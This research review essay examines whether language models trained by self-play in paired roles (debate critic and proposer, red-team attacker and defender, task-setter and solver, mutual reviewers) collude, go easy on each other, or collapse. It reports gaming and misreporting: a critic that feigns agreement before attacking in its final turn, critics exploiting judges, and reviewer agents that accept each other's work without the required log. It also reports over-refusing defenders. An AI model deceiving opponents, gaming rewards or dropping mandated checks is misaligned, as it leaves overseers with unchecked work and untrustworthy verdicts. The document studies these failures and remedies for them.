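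According to the same sentence, critics with frozen weights did no better than no critic. This is weak evidence against a truce, because if training had taught Bob to go easy on Alice, a critic that had never trained with her should have protected the judge better than Bob did. Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside Alice is essential. However, the frozen critics may have failed for other reasons, such as being less capable.

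In 2026 work summarized by Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues found that adding critiques raised accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little. They approximated training by sampling several responses and keeping the best. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't show whether leniency would build up over training.

### A critic that agreed before it attacked

Kenton and colleagues also discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a protocol called propose-critique-decide. A proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic responds, and a judge decides whether to accept the solution. In a longer version, the proposer replies to the critique and the critic speaks last. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was either a weaker model (Llama 3.1 8B) or another copy of the Qwen model.

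Wells and colleagues originally considered debates in which each side proposes its own solution, but the two copies often gave essentially the same one. They then either agreed or argued about superficial details. Debating a copy has this limitation even before any training. If both copies make the same mistake, neither has a reason to expose it, but this is shared error, not collusion. Giving one copy the job of criticizing the other guarantees some disagreement.

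In their runs, the critic learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer version with the weaker judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. A judge that rejects most solutions can still favor correct ones. If it accepts 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, the proposer gets more reward on average for being correct.

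In the longer version, the critic also learned to deceive its opponent. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Someone who read only the first critique might have concluded that the copies were going easy on each other. But the agreement was part of an attack, so a researcher who counts concessions should count only those that last until the end of the debate.

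Wells and colleagues attributed the harsh critiques to the fact that the critic always had the last word and always gained from a rejection, with no reward for honesty. Their plots came from one random seed, so the exact timing could vary between runs. They also used an easier set of problems than Kenton and colleagues, who point out that the model could already solve most of that easier set at the start. But critics in both experiments learned to raise objections whether or not they were justified, which is exploitation of the judge rather than collusion.

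### What a direct test would require

None of these researchers tested whether self-play makes debaters collude. Others have prompted debaters to lie and collude on certain topics, then trained them. Such experiments can show whether training removes collusion, but not whether it would produce collusion without prompting.

The hostility in these experiments is also weak evidence of how debaters would behave if a truce earned them more reward. Kenton and colleagues kept the total reward constant, apart from penalties that each player could avoid on its own. Wells and colleagues compared each role's rewards only with other rewards for the same role, which keeps the two players' incentives separate. The debaters attacked each other, as the earlier analysis predicts under those conditions.

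A direct test would therefore be to penalize the debaters for every word and give each of them the sum of both rewards, so that each gains when the other holds back. If Bob then began to concede on solutions with known errors, but kept attacking them in a second run with separate rewards, the shared reward would be the likely cause.

It would also help to freeze the final Alice, train a new critic only to beat her, and compare the new critic's votes with the old Bob's. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained alone can't be used for this because it faced solutions from an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash model, not from an Alice trained with Bob, and it wasn't rewarded for beating her.

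Tasks without checkable answers are harder still. Kenton and colleagues, in a summary of their work, give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that is easy to maintain as well as code that passes tests. They have not yet trained debaters on such tasks, and warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

Leniency would also be harder to recognize. On a mathematics problem, a researcher can check the answer to see whether a concession was honest, but if Bob accepts that a program is well organized, there may be no agreed answer to compare with. Researchers could plant definite faults, such as a reversed finding in a summary of a report, and record whether Bob mentions them. But they can't do this for pure matters of judgment, such as whether a research plan is worth pursuing, because no one can plant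 a fault that every expert would recognize.

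## Does an attacker that shares weights with its defender stop attacking?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In self-play red teaming, one language model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the same model learns to answer them safely. The attacker therefore has to write the kind of text that the defender learns to refuse, a conflict that debaters don't face. Several research teams have argued that one set of weights can't serve both roles well. In experiments so far, small models with shared weights have produced weaker attacks, but no attacker has stopped attacking.

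### One model in both roles

The argument began with Self-RedTeam, the system introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In each round, the attacker rewrites a seed prompt. It should turn a harmful seed into a disguised request with the same aim, and a harmless seed into a prompt that only looks harmful. The defender then responds to the rewritten prompt. Both roles reason privately before they write.

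A separate classifier then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmlessness of its response, and another for refusing when it should and answering when it should. If each amount is one point, the defender's reward is:

| Defender's response | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
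|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | 2 | 0 |
| **Answers without harm** | 0 | 2 |
| **Answers harmfully** | −2 | 0 |

The attacker's reward from the contest is the negative of the defender's. Each role can also earn a small bonus for using the required format, and the attacker can earn another for keeping the seed's original intent. The training program credits each role's text only with that role's reward, as in the debate example, where this taught the model to attack. It also normalizes the two roles' rewards separately, which the Self-RedTeam paper found critical for learning both roles in one model.

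The resulting defenders were safer. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful prompts, self-play reduced the share of prompts that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered harmfully from 74.2 percent to 37.2 percent. Training the model only as a defender, on fixed prompts, reduced it to 50.5 percent. Attacks from outside the training game also worked less often. But Self-RedTeam's attacker had sent only single prompts, and one method that spreads its attack over several turns still succeeded in 66 percent of cases, down from 76 percent.

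### What the equilibrium guarantees

The Self-RedTeam paper proves that, in a simplified version of the game, the defender responds safely to every prompt if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium. In this version, an unsafe response earns the defender −1, a safe one earns 0 or more, and a refusal always earns 0.

The proof starts by assuming that, at equilibrium, some prompt still gets an unsafe response. The attacker could then send only that prompt and give the defender a payoff of −1. At equilibrium the attacker must already do at least that well, so the defender's average payoff is at most −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that the players were at an equilibrium.

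This argument assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but a language model samples its responses. Suppose the equilibrium is worth 0 and there is a harmless prompt that the attacker never sends. The defender might answer it well half the time, for a reward of 1, and harmfully half the time, for −1. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, and the players stay at equilibrium even though the defender is sometimes unsafe. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out harmful answers, because refusing would earn more.

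Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the reward model rates the response as safe.

### Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium

In May 2026, La Malfa and colleagues pointed out that a useless defender, one that refuses every prompt, can satisfy the Self-RedTeam theorem. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe response scores above 0. The defender then can't do better than refuse. The attacker can't do better either, because it scores 0 against this defender whatever it sends.

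The same attacker is at equilibrium with an ideal defender that refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. Both defenders earn 0 and can respond identically to everything the attacker sends. They differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends, so the reward can't favor the ideal defender.

Much of the same team extended this result to conversations of several turns in an October follow-up, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Their game scores only safety, so no response can earn more than a refusal. Refusing everything is therefore a best response to every attacker, even one that sends some harmless prompts.

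Self-RedTeam's actual rewards differ from those in its theorem. Half of the seeds are harmless, to stop the defender from refusing everything. In the table above, refusing a harmless prompt earns 0 and answering it well earns 2, so a defender that recognizes harmless prompts should answer them.

The defender again has an incentive to refuse if the attacker's disguises are good enough. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that can't tell them apart averages a reward of 1 by refusing everything and 0 by doing whatever it is asked. Something like this may have happened in one of Self-RedTeam's comparison runs. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98.4 percent of harmless prompts that looked suspicious before training, and 52.8 percent after self-play without private reasoning. After self-play with private reasoning and some extra training on ordinary conversations, it complied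 with 93.6 percent.

Shared weights don't cause this problem, since a defender with its own weights would face the same rewards. In the October experiments, where the attacker and defender had separate weights, a Gemma model's refusal rate on harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.1 to 10.6 percent.

### What sharing weights adds

La Malfa and colleagues also criticize how the two roles' updates combine. Let *r* be the defender's reward for one round, −*r* the attacker's, and *V* the average of *r* for a model that plays both roles with the same weights. The defender's objective is *V* and the attacker's is −*V*, so the objectives and their gradients sum to zero whatever the weights are. Training on the sum of the two full gradients would therefore never change the model.

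Self-RedTeam avoids this because each role's reward changes only the probability of that role's own text. Write *y*_A for the attack and *y*_D for the response. The weights affect *V* through both texts, so its gradient has two parts:

∇*V* = *a* + *d*, where

*a* = E[*r* ∇ log π(*y*_A)] and *d* = E[*r* ∇ log π(*y*_D | *y*_A)].

Here E means the average over rounds. Moving the weights along *d* improves the responses. Moving them along *a* would make the attacks easier to resist, so the attacker's update is −*a*. The combined update is

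*d* − *a* = E[*r* (∇ log π(*y*_D | *y*_A) − ∇ log π(*y*_A))].

La Malfa and colleagues also derive this expression, but they present it as the sum of the two objectives' gradients, which is zero. It is actually the sum of two partial gradients, one for each role's own text, and these need not cancel.

They then consider two cases. If the defender resists an attack and earns a positive reward, the update makes its response more likely and the attack less likely. They conclude that the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle instead of discovering stronger ones. But an attacker with separate weights would receive the same reward of −*a*. Any attacker that learns from reward gives up attacks that fail, which is part of how it finds better ones. If the defender resisted by refusing, the theorem's scoring gives *r* = 0, so neither the attack nor the refusal becomes more or less likely.

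If the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful response less likely. The model writes the two texts under different instructions, and a large enough network could learn both changes. La Malfa and colleagues describe the changes as colliding, but they do so only to the extent that learning to refuse as defender also makes the model worse at writing attacks, or learning to attack makes it worse at refusing.

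To see how much this matters, we can ask how one small update changes the attacker's success against a defender that stays fixed. With separate weights, success grows in proportion to ‖*a*‖², the squared length of the attacker's update. With shared weights, the defender's update moves the attacker too, and the growth is proportional to

‖*a*‖² − *a*·*d* = ‖*a*‖² (1 + *c* ‖*d*‖/‖*a*‖).

The number *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, −*a* and *d*. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.5 halves the attacker's progress, and a cosine of −1 stops both roles from progressing, even though each could still improve if it had its own weights. That would be the stagnant middle ground that La Malfa and colleagues predict, but we can't tell from the algebra how close real training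 comes to it.

### The measured conflict is tiny

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues measured this cosine in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, using 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts. For each conversation, they calculated the update that training would make for each role.

| Updates compared | Average cosine | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained model in both roles, shared weights** | −0.0083 | −0.0100 to −0.0066 |
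| **Separately trained roles, as if they shared weights** | −0.0062 | −0.0078 to −0.0047 |
| **Separately trained roles, in their own weights** | −0.00008 | −0.00020 to 0.00003 |

The conflict is clearly distinguishable from zero only with shared weights. With separate weights, it couldn't cause interference anyway, because each role's update changes different weights. The opposing rewards seem to cause the conflict. When the researchers ignored the rewards and simply made each role's text more likely, the cosine with shared weights became positive (0.059).

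But a cosine of −0.0083 means the two updates are almost perpendicular, at an angle of about 90.5 degrees. If they are equally long, sharing weights reduces the attacker's progress by about 0.8 percent. To stop the attacker, the defender's update would have to be about 120 times as long as the attacker's. The result depends partly on how rewards are assigned. When the researchers used only the final verdict on each conversation instead of scoring every turn, the cosine on harmful prompts was about −0.057, which would reduce the attacker's progress by about 6 percent if the updates were equally long.

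These figures describe single conversations, whereas a training step averages over many. The researchers' control suggests that averaging would not reveal a stronger conflict hidden by random variation in single conversations. When they paired the attacker's update from one harmful conversation with the defender's update from another, the average cosine was slightly positive, at 0.00095. A batch of *n* conversations contains *n* matched pairs and *n*(*n* − 1) mismatched ones. If all the updates are about equal in magnitude, the mismatched pairs would outweigh the conflict in any batch of 12 or more. However, the researchers give no interval for the 0.00095, so it may not differ from zero.

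The conflict is systematic, as La Malfa and colleagues say, but these numbers aren't evidence that it would stop an attacker. They calculated the updates without training a model with shared weights, so they couldn't see whether the conflict grows during training. It might also be larger in small models, which have less capacity to separate the roles.

### Giving each role its own adapter

In May, La Malfa and colleagues proposed a remedy that freezes the original model and trains two small sets of additional weights, called adapters, one for each role. Each adapter changes how the frozen model behaves, but training one doesn't change the other. In their experiments, the adapters increased the model's parameter count by about 1 to 3 percent.

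They compared this method with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The table shows how often each defender gave a harmful answer to WildJailbreak's disguised prompts.

| Model size | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 billion** | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| **7 billion** | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| **14 billion** | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Separate adapters did much better than Self-RedTeam in the smallest model and slightly worse in the other two. The paper's seven measures of how the defenders handled harmful prompts show the same trend. Separate adapters did better on all seven at 3 billion parameters, each method did better on three at 7 billion, with one tie, and Self-RedTeam did better on five at 14 billion.

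The comparison also depends on whose Self-RedTeam results are used. La Malfa and colleagues measured 66.1 percent for the largest model, while Self-RedTeam's designers reported 37.2 percent on the same benchmark. The two papers' figures for the original model are much closer, at 84.5 and 74.2 percent. The gap makes the case for separate adapters less certain, though different evaluation settings or different versions of the trained model could explain it.

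The attackers showed a clearer difference. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful goals and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the attacks worked. They tested the attackers on the original model and then on defenders trained with the other method, which is a form of cross-play.

| Attacker | Target | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-RedTeam** | Original model | 18% | 9% |
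| **Separate adapter** | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| **Self-RedTeam** | Separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
| **Separate adapter** | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The tests on the original model are better evidence about the attackers because both attackers faced the same target. In the cross-play tests, the attacker and the defender both change, so attacks could fail because the attacker is weak or because the defender is strong.

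The attackers with shared weights were weaker, but these results don't show that sharing weights was the reason. At 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of the prompt itself. That model's average score on five tests of reasoning and general knowledge also fell from 74.5 to 67.1 percent, while the model with separate adapters scored 73.8 percent. Retraining all of the small model's weights may have damaged it. At 7 billion parameters, the attacker usually wrote complete prompts, but they were shorter and more direct, and the original model refused more of them.

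The two methods also used different learning rates, and Self-RedTeam changes every weight in the model, while the adapters leave the original weights alone. A fairer test would compare one adapter trained for both roles with a separate adapter for each, keeping the learning rates and the total number of trained weights the same. If the single adapter's attacker were just as strong, damage from full retraining would be a likelier explanation than weight sharing. Adapter training also broke down in one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, and the defender gave harmful answers to nearly every disguised prompt.

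### Attackers that won't attack

Two other systems use entirely separate models for the attacker and the defender. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues train the two in turns, freezing one while the other learns. They give conflicting gradients as a reason not to share weights. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train both models at the same time in AdvGame, described in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They warn that with shared weights, the attacker might learn to refuse to write attacks.

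Both teams had to deal with attackers that refused to attack, even though they used separate models. Llama 3.1 8B had already been through safety training and often refused when Wen and colleagues asked it to rewrite harmful prompts, so they first had to train it on examples of attacks. Paulus and colleagues instead used a version of the model with its refusals removed. An attacker can therefore refuse because of its earlier training rather than because of self-play. This is easier to fix with separate models, because a developer can make the attacker less likely to refuse without making the defender less safe.

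Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their two warnings create a dilemma for shared weights. If the model is safe under every instruction, it can't attack, and if it can still attack, a user might find the instruction that makes it do so. Self-RedTeam's results suggest that a model can behave differently in the two roles. Self-RedTeam also trained a Llama model whose refusals had been removed, and which gave harmful answers to 99.1 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. After self-play in both roles, that fell to 24.0 percent. However, this doesn't show what the model would do if a user gave it the attacker's instructions.

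AdvGame also drops the requirement that the rewards add up to a constant. Paulus and colleagues argue that if the attacker's reward were the reverse of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests or to deflect harmless ones. Both players now score poorly when the defender writes gibberish, so they share an interest in avoiding it. A truce still isn't worthwhile, because any intelligible answer that raises one player's reward lowers the other's.

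### Why this would be collapse

If Self-RedTeam's attacker did ease off, the loss of opposition that La Malfa and colleagues describe would be collapse rather than collusion. The contest is zero-sum, so weaker attacks would raise the defender's reward and lower the attacker's by the same amount. The attacker can earn the bonuses for format and for keeping the seed's intent while attacking as hard as it can, so they give it no reason to ease off.

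The rewards in *Reflections and Fragments* leave a little more room for collusion. The two roles' rewards add up to −0.3 when the defender refuses a genuine attack and to 0.2 when the attack partly succeeds, so both could gain if the defender let some attacks partly succeed and the attacker settled for that. The training doesn't push them toward this, because each adapter learns only from its own role's reward. Crediting both roles with the sum would. The total is −1 when the attacker poses no real threat, so the pair would do worst if the attacker stopped attacking.

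Self-RedTeam's attacker also appears to have kept trying. For comparison, Self-RedTeam trained another attacker against a defender that never changed, and 86.3 percent of that attacker's attacks used a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent. The self-play attacks were also 17.8 percent more diverse in meaning and much less predictable to the original model. When the defender changes, tactics that worked earlier in training stop earning reward, so training favors new ones.

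This is compatible with the weaker attacks that La Malfa and colleagues found. The Self-RedTeam experiments compared a changing defender with a fixed one, while La Malfa and colleagues compared shared weights with separate ones. An attacker can also try many tactics and be poor at all of them. Self-play doesn't guarantee variety either, because without private reasoning it produced the least varied attacks of any setup, including training against a fixed defender.

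The attacker's success rate fell during training in Self-RedTeam as the defender improved, but it would also fall if the attacker were getting worse. The defender's results on outside benchmarks are more informative. Self-play made the defender more robust than training on fixed prompts did, which would be surprising if the attacker had stopped producing useful attacks. To find out how many weaknesses the attacker missed, one could freeze the final defender and train a new attacker, with its own weights, solely to beat it.

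## Do copies that set, solve or review each other's work come to agree too easily?

A reviewer should agree whenever the work is right, so agreeing too easily is harder to notice in a reviewer than between an attacker and a defender, which should disagree. Researchers have found excessive agreement both in models that answer their own questions and in pairs of agents that review each other. It came mostly from the rewards and from errors that both sides shared. There is little evidence that the partner had to be a copy for this to happen.

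### One model sets the tasks and solves them

Pu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, to write short Python programs and to predict what they print. The same weights played task-setter and solver. The solver answered each question 16 times. In some runs, an answer earned 1 if it matched the output of a Python interpreter and 0 if it didn't. In others, the solver earned an agreement reward that ignored the truth. If *k* of the 16 answers were the same, each of those *k* answers earned

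*R* = *k*/16.

The agreement reward strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give the wrong answer, 0, and the other 4 give the right answer, 7. Each wrong answer earns 0.75, the share of attempts that gave it, and each right answer earns 0.25. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of about +0.6 and the right ones about −1.7. The update therefore makes the right answer rarer. If the 12 matching answers had been right, the update would have made the right answer more common.

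The task-setter's reward was 1 − *s*, where *s* was the share of eight further attempts that the solver got right. An attempt counted as right if it matched the interpreter's output in some runs, or the task-setter's own claimed answer in others. Some runs also had a filter that kept a program only if it ran without errors and printed the same output twice. The table shows the accuracy of each of the seven configurations on Python and on a small artificial language for integer arithmetic.

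| Standard for the task-setter's reward | Standard for the solver's reward | Filter | Python | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True output** | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| **True output** | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| **Claimed output** | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| **True output** | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| **Claimed output** | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
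| **True output** | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| **Claimed output** | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the accuracies were about 0.14 and 0.53. With the filter, every configuration learned, including those whose solver never saw a true answer. Without the filter, all four Python runs collapsed, for two different reasons.

In the two runs with the agreement reward, the solver came to give the same wrong answer on all 16 attempts. This was easier with ambiguous Python programs, whose output can change from run to run, for example because the order of items in a set varies. No attempt can be right about such a program, so all 16 can settle on a stock answer, whereas a few attempts may correctly trace a program with a definite output and break the consensus. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had converged on wrong answers, bad tasks earned more reward than good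 ones.

In the other two runs, the solver's reward depended on the interpreter's output, but the task-setter filled the training pool with ambiguous programs, for which that output was arbitrary. So the solver learned almost nothing from the reward. In the arithmetic language, where every valid expression has exactly one answer, the same two configurations stayed near their starting accuracy.

The filter never checked the solver's answers. It probably worked because a program with a definite output has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so attempts that trace the code correctly agree, while mistaken attempts tend to give different answers. Agreement is then a reasonable sign that an answer is correct.

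The agreement reward can also let both roles earn their maximum while the developer gets a useless model. If both rewards depend on the true output, the solver averages *s* and the task-setter earns 1 − *s*, so the total is always 1. With the agreement reward, the solver earns 1 when all 16 attempts share a wrong answer, and so does a task-setter whose reward depends on the true output. This outcome fits the definition of collusion used here, although the task-setter may not have to do anything to bring it about. The agreement reward could produce the same collapse on a fixed set of ambiguous tasks.

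### A task-setter with access to the truth

Without the filter, the solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the task-setter's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Such a task-setter writes clean, well-formed programs, and the researchers think the solver collapses sooner because it reaches a false consensus fastest on these.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other finding, that consensus is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The rewards could provide another explanation. A task-setter judged against the truth earns the most from tasks that the solver gets wrong. On those tasks, the solver's most common answer is likely to be wrong, and the agreement reward makes that answer even more common. A task-setter judged against its own claims can also earn reward when the solver is right and the claim is wrong. Pu and colleagues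 did not test either explanation.

The paradox depends on how fast the runs collapsed in Python, since both ended near zero. In the arithmetic language, the run with access to the truth ended with higher accuracy than the run without it (0.38 versus 0.18).

Pu and colleagues also loosened the filter in steps while using the agreement reward. When they let in 5 percent of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20 percent got through, then fell to 0.004 at 40 percent. A developer watching only test accuracy would have had little warning of that drop.

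The exact thresholds may not be reliable. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5 percent through. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter. Oddly, this late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, which random variation between runs may partly explain.

### Errors that running the code can't reveal

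Running a program in an interpreter doesn't show whether it does what it was supposed to do. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested what happens when the task-setter misunderstands its own task. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". In self-play, the model then wrote a one-sentence specification, such as a request to count prices of at most 16, and a program to carry it out. The program's output became the answer key, and the solver saw only the specification and the input.

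In the first round of one run, the answer key matched the misreading on all 431 tasks the researchers could check. After three rounds of training on such keys, the solver was right at most 3 percent of the time on questions that exposed the error. When the key instead came from a program by the original model, without the planted error, the solver was right between 23 and 58 percent of the time in four runs.

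This is shared error. The same model without the planted misreading wrote the better key, so a closely related model can be a useful checker if it doesn't have the same error. In practice, developers don't know in advance which errors a model has.

Even a correct answer key may not fix an error that the model makes on almost every attempt. Chauhan and colleagues had also planted a second error, which made the model count from zero when asked for "the *k*-th smallest" number. They trained only on tasks that the solver got right between one and seven times out of eight. The model's answers almost never matched a correct key on the tasks that could have corrected this error, so the filter discarded them. In one run, six rounds reduced the error only from 100 to 96 percent of answers.

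Running code did correct errors about how Python works. The base model answered that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to 54, the nearest even number. Training on answers from executed code cut this kind of error from about 61 percent of answers to about 4 percent.

### One model writes the code and its tests

A developer can also have one model write both programs and the tests for them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Code-A1* that if the model can read the program when it writes the tests, it will engage in "self-collusion", writing trivial tests because the reward for passing them offsets the penalty for setting them.

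Whether this happens should depend on credit assignment. Take the rewards that Wang and colleagues use when there are no earlier tests to compare with. If the program passes a share *q* of the tests, the programmer earns *q*. If a share *v* of the tests are valid, the tester earns ½*v* + ½(1 − *q*). The sum is

½ + ½*v* + ½*q*,

which rises with *q*. A model credited with the sum would do best by writing valid tests that its program always passes. If the program credits the tests only with the tester's reward, easy tests lose reward, even when the same weights wrote the code.

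Wang and colleagues avoided the risk of self-collusion by training two separate models, one to write programs and one to test them. They compared this pair with a single model that did both jobs but had to write its tests without seeing the program, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single model that could see the program would have colluded with itself. With their smallest models, the pair averaged 56.95 percent on three programming benchmarks and the single model averaged 55.88 percent. When they hid the program from the separate tester too, the pair's average fell to 55.00 percent. The pair's advantage therefore seems to have come from letting the tester read the program, and separate weights gave no benefit without that.

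### Two reviewers that stop checking

In the examples so far, an interpreter or a formula set the rewards, but when two agents review each other, their verdicts decide whether work passes. Shi, Zhang and Yang designed the worker-and-reviewer game that Luo and colleagues and Cahyono later used. Each agent completes a task and must see its partner's complete log before accepting the partner's work. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but five rounds of messages allow only about 1,000. According to Luo and colleagues, Shi, Zhang and Yang found that agents started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6 percent of interactions across ten models.

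The earlier comparison of 10*p* points for accepting with 10(1 − *p*) for rejecting shows why. Accepting scores more whenever

10*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > ½.

An agent gains by accepting its partner's work whenever the partner is right more often than wrong, even if the agent doesn't know whether a particular piece of work is right. The inequality doesn't include the partner's verdict, so the agent gains by accepting even if the partner rejects everything. In the debate example, each player gained from the other's restraint and was tempted to break the truce. Here, each reviewer gains by dropping its own checks, so two agents can end up colluding without offering each other anything.

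Accurate feedback teaches the agents to accept work without a log. When an untrained agent in Luo and colleagues' experiment rejected work because the log was missing, the work was in fact good in 91 percent of cases, and the agent was told that its verdict had been wrong. After one such correction, the chance that the agent would accept work without the log in the next episode was 30 percent, and after the third it was 83 percent. The agents learned this shortcut in context, and none of them had to intend to deceive anyone.

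The reward seems necessary to start the process. Cahyono ran 45 pairs for ten episodes without any reward, and none of them colluded. But task success alone doesn't predict how often a model colludes. Luo and colleagues rescored Shi, Zhang and Yang's recordings on ten task sequences. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success, 91.5 percent, and it colluded in 82 percent of its episodes, meaning that both agents accepted without the log. Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 86 percent of its tasks but colluded in only 14 percent of episodes.

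The agents may have had a sensible reason to break the rule, since they could not approve anything while following it. Cahyono accepts that this explains how the behavior starts, but not why it continues after the reward stops. When Cahyono told colluding pairs that rewards were no longer given, both agents still accepted in 56, 100 and 97 percent of episodes, depending on the model. Whoever wrote the rule also loses the check it was meant to provide, even if most of the unchecked work is good.

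### Why penalties are a weak remedy

The obvious remedy is to penalize a reviewer for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues worked out how large the penalty would have to be. Let a correct verdict earn +1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. A reviewer without the log then expects

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.

Accepting has the higher expected reward if

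λ < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.87, the right side is 1.48/0.13, or about 11.4. The penalty for accepting one piece of faulty work would therefore have to be more than 12 times the reward for a correct verdict. At *p* = 0.95 the threshold is 36, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 196. The better the workers are, the larger the penalty has to be, because faulty work turns up too rarely for a small penalty to discourage blind acceptance. Luo and colleagues add that large, rare penalties make the training signal noisy.

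A penalty for every acceptance without the log doesn't depend on *p*, but it can come too late. In one of Cahyono's experiments, colluding agents lost 10 points each time they accepted without the log, so an unsupported acceptance could never score higher than a rejection. Even so, across three models, both agents accepted in 66, 100 and 98 percent of the next four episodes. They saw only a lower total and may not have worked out the cause. A message naming the violation reduced collusion to 19 percent in GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 percent in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 86 percent in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

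### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

Luo and colleagues' training method, PROVE, gives each verdict a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete log received, work correct** | +1 | −1 |
| **Complete log received, work faulty** | −1 | +1 |
| **Complete log not received** | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better by 1, whatever *p* is. Rejecting everything still isn't the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns +1 instead of 0. A simple program checks the evidence by looking for the log's text in the messages. The agents still see the game's original points during training, so they have to learn to follow the rule while the original scoring keeps marking them wrong.

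PROVE also credits each kind of action separately. A private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, which it influences. A message gets the average of both reviewers' rewards. Work on the agent's own task gets +1 if the result is right and −1 if wrong. Sharing credit for messages is safe here because accepting without the log never raises either reviewer's reward.

PROVE produced the fall in collusion described earlier, from 65.0 to 1.0 percent of episodes. Training took only 192 interactions of six episodes each, and the tests used new task sequences of ten episodes. Success on the agents' own tasks went from 87.0 to 86.5 percent. Collusion also fell when the rule was reworded and when the message limit was halved or doubled.

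The worker and the reviewer share weights, so training the model as a reviewer without also giving it credit for its own work made it a worse worker. After four training updates, task success was 80.8 percent without that credit, compared with 86.7 percent for the full method.

In a version of the game where the messages could carry the log, the agents accepted about 92 percent of the time once it arrived, as they had before training, so they had not simply learned to reject. But 33.0 percent of all verdicts were acceptances without a verbatim copy, down from 47.5 percent. In many of those cases, the agent had received the log in a slightly different format, or at least 90 percent of it. The method also depends on a rule that a program can enforce, so it wouldn't work for one such as "accept only if the argument is convincing".

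A game can also discourage a model from accepting every criticism by including bad advice. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model solve mathematics problems and then answer a critic. The critic tried to help if the solution was wrong and invented an error if it was right. The solver wasn't told which the critic was doing, so accepting every criticism would have ruined its correct solutions.

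A model could still be rewarded for ignoring every criticism if most solutions were right, as in the reviewing game. The researchers therefore trained on equal numbers of correct first answers, cases where the model resisted a misleading criticism and cases where it corrected an error. After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on a set of hard problems rose from 49.4 to 51.7 percent. The researchers credit much of the second round's gain to stronger attacks by the misleading critic.

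### Models that go easy on their own work

A model may also be lenient without any reward for it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. The models rated the same action both when the user presented it in a new conversation and when it appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own output.

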